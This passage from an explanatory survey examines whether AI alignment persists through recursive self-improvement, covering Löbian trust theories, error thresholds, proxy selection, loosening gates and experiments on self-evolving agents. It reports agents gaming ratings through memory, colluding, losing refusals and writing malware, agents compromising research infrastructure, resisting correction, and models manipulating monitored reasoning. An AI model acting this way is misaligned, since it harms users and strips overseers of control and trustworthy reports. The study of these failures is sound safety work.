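Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed a simple way around the obstacle, in which each version trusts a slightly weaker theory than its own. Let T0 be standard set theory, and let each T(n+1) be T(n) plus axioms stating that the theorems of T(n) are true. An agent that starts with T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T0 and can no longer use this argument to approve a successor.

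A result by Benja Fallenstein removes the limit on the number of rewrites. It gives an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory can prove that the next one is reliable, but only about claims of the form "for every number *n*, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. One such claim is "up to time step *n*, the AI has not destroyed the world", if a computer can simulate the environment. Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of discounted utility also fit this form if the quantities involved are computable. They consider this approach more promising, but still only a partial solution.

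Researchers have also tried replacing proof with probability. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents Paul Christiano's system, in which an agent assigns probabilities to statements about its own beliefs. Fallenstein later found that this system has the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, so limited computing power doesn't remove the difficulty. After a MIRI workshop on the subject, *Vingean Reflection* described the existing solutions as "by no means satisfactory", even though they handled both the obstacle and the paradox.

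*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) is a more recent attempt that studies agents that maximise expected utility and never need to prove anything. It starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The agents use updateless decision theory, so they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they are in. If such an agent picks its whole policy in a single calculation, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how it thinks, so it does not cover cases like the blackmailer who can read an agent's goals.

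Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this theorem, because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a decision it cannot predict. They also prove a version for agents that choose one action at a time. This version also assumes that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action it chooses also looks at least as good when the agent considers that action separately. They call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming that the agent trusts itself. They present all of these results as preliminary sketches.

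Dual-loop designs avoid much of the problem because the verifier does not change. The gate requires a proof in T that each new version has a certain property. Because the designers trust T, they can conclude, reasoning outside T, that the property holds, so no version has to prove that the next version's verifier is reliable. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes something similar for self-modifying programs, where every modification must carry a proof, and considers the idea worth revisiting given progress in verification and language models. The obstacle can return if the specification covers the system's behavior after future updates, because the verifier would then have to prove that its own future verdicts are correct. A fixed gate also has other limits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in general, no computable gate can accept every improvement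 and reject everything else.

### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they always take the best available action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined agents that fall slightly short of perfect rationality in one of four ways: they choose slightly worse actions than the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discount the future too heavily. Self-modification becomes progressively more harmful only in the first case.

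Suppose the agent's initial choice is within ε of the best possible expected utility. If it can rewrite itself, the most it can lose from step *t* onwards, compared with its original policy, is:

```
worst-case loss at step t  =  min( ε / γ^(t-1),  1 / (1 - γ) )
```

The second term is the most that any agent can earn, so an agent that loses that much has lost everything. The first term grows exponentially because of discounting. Seen from the start, a loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ, so an agent that tolerates a discounted loss of up to ε can lose as much as ε/γ^(t−1) at that step.

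With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the most an agent can earn is 10. Its worst-case loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45 and the full 10 from step 67 onwards. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. It installs a new policy at every step and, with these numbers, plays perfectly for 66 steps and then as badly as possible forever. The loss from the bad play, discounted to the first step, is 0.9^66 × 10, or slightly less than 0.01, so the whole plan counts as nearly optimal. By contrast, an agent that cannot rewrite itself and always chooses within ε of the best never loses more than ε from any step onwards.

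The other three imperfections can reduce performance, but the loss does not grow with time. With γ still at 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the utility function causes a loss of at most 0.2. If the agent's predicted probabilities can be wrong by 0.01 at each step, the loss is at most about 1.65. These agents still choose the best action by their own beliefs and values, so they never install a successor that they consider worse.

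The loss matters if the designers added discounting to make the calculation manageable but still care about later steps. If they really care so much less about those steps, they have lost only ε. The formula describes the worst case, so it does not show that a typical agent would deteriorate this way or this fast. It also assumes that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that no person can correct it, neither of which is assumed in a dual-loop design. In the worst-case example, a gate that tested each new policy before installing it would reject the one that begins to lose.

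### Whether trained models have goals to protect

Premise 1 is the most doubtful for today's AI systems. The theorems describe agents that consult an explicit utility function when deciding whether to rewrite themselves. A trained language model has no such separate component, and its apparent values can change with the circumstances. In Kaplan's experiment, a model with unchanged weights scored 30 points lower on one measure of alignment when it answered without reasoning first.

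*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) studies models that can preserve an assigned goal only by causing harm. According to its review of earlier research, models have structured priorities when values conflict, but these depend on how researchers elicit them. In one study, the priorities shifted when researchers replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. In the trading simulation by Menon and colleagues, some models dropped their assigned goal as soon as they got a new one, while others kept pursuing it.

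Some values do persist when models rewrite their own instructions. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports on 54 runs in which language models repeatedly revised their own prompts. Three values appeared across all the models, and they were already present in the first prompt each model settled on. Other values varied by model. Acknowledging uncertainty appeared in six to nine runs for each of the Claude models and GPT-5.1, but in only one run each for GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini. Gemini kept changing its persona and did not settle on a set of values. This is some evidence of stability, but a value that a model writes into its prompt may not govern what it does, and a model may write the same value each time simply because it tends to produce such text. Values could persist in these ways even if the model never rejected a rewrite to protect its goals.

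Omohundro expected unclear goals to be temporary because he argued that self-improving systems would be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. If he is right, later systems may fit premise 1 better than present ones. But a model with conflicting tendencies could settle on many different utility functions, and the argument gives no reason to expect the one its designers would have picked. Alignment could erode while the agent clarifies its goals, and the agent would then protect the goals it ended up with.

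Goal preservation helps only if the goals are right. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function would resist its designers' attempts to correct it. Designers might try to avoid this by building an agent that learns its goals over time. Depending on how the learning works, however, such an agent may prefer to rewrite itself to stop learning, because its current utility function gives it no reason to adopt a different one. It would then keep any mistakes still in its goals.

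## How repeated copying and selection can reduce alignment

A system that makes no effort to protect its goals may still keep them, if the process that updates it happens to preserve them. Gong and colleagues describe that process in terms borrowed from evolution: proposals supply variation, an acceptance test selects among them, and stored state carries the results into later versions. Alignment can decline through four mechanisms:

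- copying error, in which an update loses a good property by accident;
- selection on a proxy, in which the acceptance test favours candidates that lack the property;
- flawed teaching, in which a model passes on its faults through the training tasks it builds and checks for its successor;
- a loosening gate, in which updates weaken the acceptance rule itself.

They need different conditions, so a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

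### Copying error

Suppose a model asks for permission before deleting data, and each update preserves this habit with probability 0.99. Even if nothing in the process favours losing the habit, the chance that it survives *n* updates is 0.99^*n*, which is 90% after 10 updates, 50% after 69 and 37% after 100.

These errors arise when an update re-creates a behaviour, as when one model learns from another's answers or an agent condenses a long record into a short note. Duplicating weights or code doesn't cause them, because computers copy files exactly. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* compares re-creating behaviour to the telephone game, since an instruction to check work carefully could turn into an instruction to make the work look carefully checked. The losses can also be much larger than 1% per update. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive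 Self-Distillation*, one model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%.

The calculation assumes that losses are independent, that nobody inspects the result and that a lost habit never returns. If a gate catches nine out of ten losses and keeps the old version each time, the habit's chance of surviving each update rises from 99% to 99.9%. It then has a 90% chance of surviving 100 updates, but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000.

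### Eigen's error threshold

Biology has a theory of how much copying error selection can offset. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen studied molecules that reproduce by copying themselves. Take a "master" sequence with *L* sites, each of which has a probability *u* of being miscopied. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − *u*)^*L*. If the master makes σ copies for every copy that an average rival makes, it persists only while its perfect copies outnumber the rival's:

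```
σ × (1 - u)^L  >  1,     or roughly     L  <  ln(σ) / u
```

With an error rate of 1% per site and a master sequence that reproduces ten times as fast as its rivals, the master can persist only if it has at most 229 sites. If back-mutations are rare enough to ignore, it makes up about 30% of the population at 100 sites and 4% at 200. At 230 it disappears despite its faster reproduction. This limit helps explain why RNA viruses, which copy themselves inaccurately, have small genomes. Organisms with DNA can have far larger ones because their cells proofread the copies.

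In a self-improving AI system, σ would represent how strongly the acceptance process favours versions that still have the good property. If the process cannot detect the property, σ is 1, and any error rate above zero eventually eliminates the property, as in the example of the model that asks for permission.

The formula does not transfer to neural networks, which have no separate sites that mutate independently and no single master sequence. The analogy supports a looser claim, that a system can keep improving only while its updates correct more errors than they introduce, and that the corrections must come from something the system does not control. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go entirely from games against itself, but the rules of the game decided who had won. A model that trains on its own answers and grades them itself has no such outside reference. The claim is plausible,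 but there is no agreed way to measure errors corrected and introduced in a training run, so it does not yet predict when a given system would start to decline.

The analogy also suggests a design. An animal's body cells mutate throughout its life, but its offspring inherit only from the germline, the cells that produce eggs and sperm. In an AI system with a protected germline, exploratory copies of the model could experiment and fail without affecting the base model, which would change only through updates that a verifier had passed. Unlike an ordinary dual-loop design, this one would also forbid training the verifier on anything the base model had produced, because a verifier locked against editing may still drift if its designers retrain it on the system's output.

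A verifier that is not allowed to learn from the system may fall behind it, and judging a very capable system's work may require a verifier at least as capable. Designers would then have to explain why they trust the verifier, which is much the same problem they had with the system.

### Selection on a proxy

Copying errors remove only the traits that selection does not maintain. Selection can also reduce alignment directly if the candidates with the highest proxy scores tend to be slightly less aligned. For example, an agent that skips permission checks may finish more tasks in the time allowed.

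Animal breeders have a formula for this situation, in which selecting for one trait changes another. Suppose the proxy score and alignment both vary across candidates in a bell curve. A candidate whose score is one standard deviation above average will, on average, have alignment that differs from the mean by ρ standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between the two. The selection intensity is how far the selected candidates' average score lies above the average of all candidates, again in standard deviations. For the top tenth it is about 1.75. The expected change is then:

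```
change per generation  =  correlation × selection intensity × spread of alignment
                       =  -0.1 × 1.75 × 1 standard deviation
                       =  -0.175 standard deviations
```

After ten generations, the average system's alignment would be 1.75 standard deviations lower than at the start, and below that of about 96% of the original population. Stricter selection speeds up this decline, but less than proportionally. Keeping only the top 1% raises the selection intensity to about 2.67.

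The calculation assumes full inheritance, meaning that offspring keep all of their parents' difference from the average. If they keep half, the decline is half as fast. The calculation also assumes constant variance. Selection reduces variation by discarding most candidates, so the decline will stop unless something produces new variation in every generation, as evolutionary search is designed to do. Finally, the calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same.

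With a correlation of +0.1, the same equation predicts that alignment *improves* by 0.175 standard deviations per generation. The argument therefore depends on the sign of a correlation that may be close to zero, and that sign may change over time. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) models the agreement between an agent's internal score and an external one as decaying under optimisation, and faster when the updates are larger. The paper offers this as a heuristic and does not derive it. Suppose the correlation starts at +0.3 and falls by 0.05 per generation, with the top tenth selected each time. Alignment rises for six generations, by a total of 1.8 standard deviations. It then stalls and begins to fall, losing the whole gain by the thirteenth generation, even though the proxy score rises throughout.

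Designers who looked only at the first six generations would conclude that the process was safe. For some proxies, mathematicians can prove that the true score eventually falls while the proxy rises.

### A simulated population of models

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied how selecting models with an imperfect alignment test affects them over many generations. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has one value for how well it scores on the test and another for how much good or harm it actually does. A belief that scores well but does harm counts as deceptive, although nothing in the simulation intends to deceive. Models that score better on the test leave more descendants, and a parameter β sets how strong this advantage is. Eicher ran most settings 50 times.

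In the simplest version, children are exact copies of their parents, and the correlation ρ between test score and true value ranges from 0 to 1. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is:

```
deceptive share  =  1/4 - arcsin(ρ) / 2π
```

That gives a starting deceptive share of 25% at a correlation of 0, about 10% at 0.8 and zero at 1. After selection with a correlation of 0, the deceptive share had risen to about 35%, and average true value was close to zero. With a perfect correlation, there were no deceptive beliefs, and true value averaged 0.40. The final test score stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 across the whole range of correlations, so an observer who saw only test scores could not have distinguished a population with many harmful beliefs from one with none.

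Deceptive beliefs sometimes became fixed (spread through the whole population), even at a correlation of 0.8. The models reproduce whole, so a harmful belief can spread because it is in the same model as beliefs that score well. Stronger selection mostly made this happen sooner and had little effect on the final share.

Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. The benign and deceptive clusters had the same average test score, so the test could filter out neutral beliefs but not separate benign from deceptive ones. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, the final deceptive share was 32%. Part of that increase may be an artefact of counting, because the 10% covers one cluster while the 32% covers every harmful belief with a positive test score, including some from the neutral cluster. True value averaged about zero when the three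 clusters were equally common.

Random mutations, which replace some inherited beliefs with new ones, let selection keep working. At the strongest setting, the average test score rose from 0.70 to 0.96. True value stayed slightly negative and fell a little further as selection strengthened. The rise in test scores fits the breeder's equation, in which change continues only if there is a supply of new variation.

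The last set of simulations tried several remedies. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not work by itself, and true value fell by 0.060. Steadily improving the correlation between test and true value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Using both together in a population that also mutated worked best. True value rose by 0.122 and the deceptive share fell by 8.7 points. The paper's conclusion says test scores also improved significantly, but its statistical test found no significant change (p = 0.554).

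Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The simulated beliefs are also independent, while a real model's values probably are not. The simulation never uses a negative correlation, and in its simplest version a positive correlation gave populations a positive true value. The simulation is best read as a warning about tests that good and harmful traits pass equally well.

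### Models that train their successors

Selection on a proxy could happen even if people wrote every test. Another problem arises when a flawed model writes its successor's training tasks or grades the answers.

"Supervising AIs improving AIs", a research agenda by Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler (around 2023), uses as its main example a model that cleans its own training data by removing text it considers factually implausible. If the model is slightly biased against some group of people, it will discard too many favourable texts about them and keep too many hostile ones. The next model learns from the filtered data, becomes more biased and filters more harshly. Mild preferences, factual mistakes and habits of style could grow in the same way. The meanings of words could also shift, so that a model's explanations no longer meant what its users thought they meant.

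The agenda treats improvements to data as riskier than improvements to algorithms. A model gets most of its behaviour from its data, whereas a faster architecture seems unlikely to favour one set of values over another. Language models were also already curating data when they were still poor at AI research, though this reason has weakened now that they do a growing share of that research. Its practical aims were scalable ways to track changes in behaviour, and benchmarks for whether a model can train itself repeatedly and remain stable.

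Whether a flaw grows depends on how much of it each generation passes on. Suppose it affects 1% of a model's answers. If each generation has 1.2 times as much of the flaw as the last, it affects about 6% of answers after ten generations. If each has 0.8 times as much, it shrinks to about 0.1%. Good checking can bring the multiplier below 1 if the checker does not share the flaw. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1%, but two copies of the same model may miss nearly the same 10%.

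AI companies already rely on AI for much of this checking. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that reinforcement learning for alignment usually uses an AI to judge whether a model's actions fit the company's written principles. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they are merged. The company estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer helps, but it would also have missed the other two-thirds.

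Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a scenario of full recursive self-improvement in which the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also allows for a good outcome, in which models are aligned and capable enough to find solutions people have not, or wise enough to stop development if they cannot. Anthropic says it is least certain about this part of the scenario.

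OpenAI's warnings are mostly about the loss of human supervision, and less about flaws passing from model to model. In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wrote that AI could become "more dangerous, less aligned" if self-improvement went ahead without enough safeguards. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI states that it does not yet know how to get safely to full, aligned recursive self-improvement, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace with capabilities.

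### A gate that loosens

The remaining mechanism can operate only if updates can change the gate, directly or indirectly. A looser gate accepts more candidates, including some real improvements that the old one rejected, so selection for fast progress can favor it.

Suppose one harmful change reaches the gate in every round, and the gate at first lets through 1% of them. If that rate stays fixed, about two get through in 200 rounds. But if each harmful change that gets through doubles the rate, the first takes 100 rounds on average, the second another 50, the third another 25, and so on. After about 198 rounds on average, seven have got through and the gate accepts every harmful change. About half of that time passes before the first failure, so a long clean record is weak evidence of how quickly such a gate could fail.

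Putting the gate in the trusted core stops the improvement loop from relaxing the rule, but people can still relax it, for instance because a competitor is ahead or the gate keeps rejecting changes they want. People can also tighten it. In the summer of 2026, after its agents compromised the company's research infrastructure, OpenAI paused some training and began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

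### The case that alignment improves

None of these mechanisms has to dominate. Following instructions and understanding what people want are useful in most tasks, so a score for usefulness may well be positively correlated with alignment. Selecting for a higher score would then also improve alignment, at least until some candidates scored higher in ways that did not help anyone.

Repair also greatly reduces the long-run effect of copying error. Suppose that each update still has a 1% chance of losing a good property, but that human correction or fresh outside data has a 9% chance per update of restoring it when it is missing. The chance of having the property then settles at 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09), or 90%. Without repair, it falls towards zero. Small amounts of outside data may be enough for some purposes. Pope cites work by Meta researchers in which mixing in 1% of the data from earlier tasks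 preserved almost all of a model's performance on those tasks. That result concerns skills, however, and if the model chooses which old examples to keep, its choices can introduce bias.

Recent commercial models provide better evidence, much of it encouraging. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that models became considerably better aligned during 2025. Among early reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests and OpenAI's o3 often lied. By Leike's account, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Simple measures, such as adding some targeted training data, nearly eliminated one kind of harmful behaviour by Claude agents.

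Others report a similar trend. Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that more capable models are better aligned on several measures. It also sees no significant collusion between models, which makes it possible to use one to monitor another. But it warns that the improvement is too small given the higher stakes. If a model misbehaves half as often but people give it ten times as much to do, there will be five times as many incidents.

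This is good evidence against the idea that alignment must decline from one generation to the next. It is weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement, because people did a great deal of work between generations to diagnose problems and change the training. Leike's main measure also relies on one model to try to provoke bad behaviour and another to judge the result. He calls it very imperfect, though the best available, and considers it broadly consistent with other tests and with users' impressions. Some models could tell that they were being tested, but Anthropic estimated that this had only a small effect on the trend. A reader replying to Leike's post raised the worry about shared blind spots, arguing that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that research done by closely related models would lose that protection.

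### What would settle the sign

A direct test would measure the correlation between acceptance score and alignment across all the candidates in a generation, including the rejected ones, because the accepted ones have already passed the filter under study. The alignment measure would have to be one that the improvement loop had never used for selection or training. If the correlation is −0.1, researchers would need roughly 800 candidates for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. Researchers would need to repeat the measurement in later generations to see whether the correlation was falling.

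Running several copies of the loop from the same starting model would separate the mechanisms. One copy could select candidates by score and another at random. If alignment declined under random selection, copying error would be the likely cause, and any further decline under selection by score would likely come from the proxy. A third copy could use a checker from an unrelated family of models, which would show how much of the decline came from errors that the model and its usual checker both miss. A fourth could have a gate that nobody could change. Running each copy with and without human correction would show whether the improvement Leike describes depends on it.

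The hardest part is finding a trustworthy measure of alignment for very capable systems. Leike points out that current methods depend on people being able to understand what models produce. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's main monitoring method, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning. Anthropic accepts that it may be impossible to build and verify tools that would show whether alignment was improving or getting worse as errors compounded.

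## What experiments on self-evolving agents have found

Most experiments so far use a simpler design than the one just described. Researchers test an agent's safety, let it improve itself on harmless tasks, and then test its safety again. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran the widest set of these tests and introduced the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They studied changes to four parts of an agent: its model's weights, its memory, its tools, and its workflow (the sequence of steps and model calls that produces an answer).

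### Training and memory

In a training method called Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding problems and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. Shao and colleagues compared four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. All four improved at mathematics, but their share of safe responses on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Before training, the two models specialised for code refused nearly a third of the 160 requests for malicious software in RedCode-Gen. Afterwards they refused 0.6% and 5%.

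Safety fell gradually when the researchers repeated the training on two of the models and tested them every ten steps for 200 steps. The decline looks more like copying error than selection on a proxy, because the invented problems were harmless and the score did not depend on refusals.

To look for the cause, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of the smaller code model on the correct solutions from one training run. Its safe rate fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after Absolute-Zero's reinforcement learning. They suggest that optimisation pressure may be the main cause. But both methods apply such pressure, so the comparison mainly shows that the training method affects how much safety a model loses, even when the data is harmless.

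SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, trains on tasks that grow harder as it improves. On 140 test tasks, the share in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The rate rose from 18% to 71% for phishing websites but fell from 44% to 12.5% for tasks involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

An agent can also become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on 50 real software bugs for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. With these notes in its prompt, it solved 60% of the bugs, up from 46%. But it refused only 87 of the 160 RedCode-Gen requests for malicious programs (54.4%), down from 159 (99.4%). It produced 33 successful malicious programs, up from one, and in the other 40 cases it neither refused nor succeeded. Deleting the notes would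 presumably restore the original behaviour.

An agent can also learn from its memory to pursue high ratings. In another test, the researchers wrote 40 fictitious work histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one history, a customer service agent had earned high ratings by giving refunds. With that history in memory, the agent refunded a customer who had only asked about the exchange policy. In one run, an AI judge found that Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in 39 of the 40 cases and GPT-5 in 14. Without the memory, none of the seven models tested took the harmful action. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the test measures how easily a misleading memory affects an agent, but not how often an agent forms one.

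A simulation of 100 customer interactions addressed the second question more directly. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, formed its own memories and answered ten test queries after every ten interactions. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed with no gradual decline to serve as a warning. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings.

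### Tools and workflows

To test tool-making, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair led the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks archive files, and the second called for the same tool in a riskier setting, such as an archive that might be malicious. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In a separate test, the researchers hid malicious code in public software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the 371 samples. These are serious security weaknesses, but neither test compared a later version of an agent with an earlier one, so they do not show that alignment eroded.

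AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, ran for 20 rounds to find an arrangement of calls to Qwen2.5-72B that would solve more programming exercises. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. The winning workflow simply had the model write three separate answers and then choose one. On RedCode-Gen, which tests whether a model will write harmful code, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

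Shao and colleagues found that the selection step favoured more detailed answers, even when these were more harmful. A short calculation shows how much this could matter. If the selection step always prefers a program to a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do. If the attempts are independent, the refusal rate becomes:

```
0.363 × 0.363 × 0.363  =  0.048
```

This is close to the observed 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are not really independent, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the calculation shows that refusals can almost disappear while the model's own tendency to refuse stays the same. A reviewer who read the new workflow would find nothing suspicious, so a gate would have to test how the whole agent behaves.

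### How far repairs helped

Shao and colleagues also tried to reverse the damage. They gave one self-trained model further training on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen to encourage safety. They told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, and added an instruction to the workflow's selection step to avoid harmful solutions.

| What changed | Safety measure | Before self-improvement | After | After repair |
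| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7B base model) | Safe responses, HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | Refusals, RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The repair recovered about 72% of the loss in the first case, 28% in the second and 24% in the third. The reminder about memories did not reduce performance, and the agent still solved 60% of the bugs. A warning to check projects for hidden dangers had a larger effect. It raised Qwen3-235B's refusals of the malicious projects from 7.3% to 69%, although the model still failed to refuse nearly a third of them.

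Each of these repairs either came after the agent had changed or relied on a better prompt. The paper also recommends running safety tests on every modified component before the agent uses it and keeping an earlier version to return to, but its experiments do not include such a gate.

### When breaking a rule pays

Absolute-Zero and AFlow did not reward unsafe behaviour. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when an agent gets more reward by departing from its training. The agents kept the same weights throughout the tests and learned from a record of past choices and rewards in the prompt.

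In the first experiment, models solved mathematics problems either directly, with a deduction of 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, with a deduction of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. A model that could solve an easy problem either way therefore scored 1.0 points directly and 0.5 with the tool. On a hard problem, the tool gave a higher expected score if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers showed the models only easy problems for up to five rounds and then tested them on hard ones.

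Two versions of Qwen3-4B had extra training to use the tool. One was trained with DPO, which uses pairs of good and bad responses, and the other with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, start to round 5 | Accuracy on hard problems, start to round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% to 24.8% | 54.8% to 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% to 28.7% | 62.4% to 49.0% |
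| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% to 17.2% | 59.2% to 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% to 47.1% | 32.5% to 25.5% |

After five rounds, the extra training no longer gave any advantage in accuracy. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 157 problems. On a test that size, the untrained model's drop of 4.5 points could be chance, but the drops of 13 and 14 points probably are not. The models learned a poor rule for deciding when a tool is worth using, which is closer to a loss of skill than to a change of goals.

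The second experiment tested collusion among eight agents built on Qwen3-8B, which each decided in each of three rounds whether to collude. Colluders gained 20% of their money if enough agents colluded and lost 20% if too few did, while the other agents kept what they had. Colluding was therefore worthwhile on average if the chance of success was above 50%. When collusion needed four agents to succeed, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO.

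Collusion then spread when it needed only two or four agents, eroding the effect of the training. When it needed six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion often fell to nearly zero by the last round. The same learning process could therefore undermine or reinforce the trained behaviour, depending on whether early attempts at collusion succeeded. It is also unclear how far the agents recognised that they were breaking a rule, because in the transcript Han and colleagues print, they describe the choice as sharing or keeping information.

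In the third experiment, eight agents bargained over a number for six rounds, some told to push it up and others to push it down. The untrained Qwen3-4B agents and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly failed to push in their assigned direction, but agents trained with DPO rarely failed in any round. Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods give limited protection against tipping. The first two experiments support this conclusion, but the third is an exception.

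### Whether closed societies of agents must become unsafe

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a group of agents that learns only from its own members cannot keep improving without becoming less safe. They support this claim with a mathematical argument, observations of a social network for AI agents, and an experiment.

The mathematics starts with an ideal distribution π*, which gives every possible output the probability it should have by human standards of safety. Let Θ(*t*) be the state of all the agents at round *t*. If each state depends only on the one before, then:

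```
I( π* ; Θ(t+1) )  ≤  I( π* ; Θ(t) )
```

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much the agents' state reveals about the ideal. The inequality means that an isolated system cannot gain information about human standards, but the two sides can be equal, so it does not show that the system must lose any.

The argument for a loss is based on sampling. If the agents train on *N* of their own outputs, a behaviour with probability *p* is missing from the training data with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. A safe response that makes up one output in 10,000 has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000. Wang and colleagues assume that if a behaviour and everything similar to it are absent, training makes that behaviour less likely on average. The assumption is reasonable, but the result is conditional: if some safe behaviours become rare enough, they tend to disappear. The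 formal statement is that isolated systems "typically" degrade, which is weaker than the paper's claim of impossibility.

The safety measure also covers more than harm. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal distribution, π*, to the agents' outputs, and it grows whenever the agents stop producing something that π* includes. A model that gave every request the same polite refusal would score very badly, though it would harm nobody. The paper acknowledges that losing variety among safe outputs can increase the divergence, but still counts this as a decline in safety.

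The observations come from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. In one thread, agents developed an invented religion called Crustafarianism, and in others they endorsed calls to escape human control. Wang and colleagues selected these examples and did not measure how common such threads were or whether they became more common. The network was also not isolated from people, and one example began when what the paper calls a user urged AIs to go on strike. In an example the paper labels a "collusion attack", an agent posted a secret access key. The agents that replied joked about it but also warned others not to use it and recommended replacing it.

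Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers ran agents built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. One system learned through reinforcement learning, and the other stored summaries in memory. The researchers then tested the agents with 50 harmful requests, adding text designed to break their safety training. Under reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of the responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Both systems also became less truthful. The memory system did so faster, but it resisted the attacks for longer.

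Two closed systems became less safe in these experiments, but showing that isolation was the cause would take a matching run with outside feedback. Twenty rounds with one small model also cannot establish that safety always declines. The Absolute-Zero models became less safe even though they had an external check on their code, which suggests that outside input is not enough by itself. The theorem does not cover a dual-loop design, because a verifier that the designers fix in advance applies their standards again in every round. Wang and colleagues list an external verifier among their remedies.

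### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The systems described so far changed one part of an agent at a time. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) let a coding agent rewrite almost all of its own program, but not the language model it ran on. The system uses test results in place of the original Gödel machine's proofs.

The process starts with an archive of one simple agent. In each iteration, the software picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring, though every agent has some chance of being picked. The parent reads the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The child then attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

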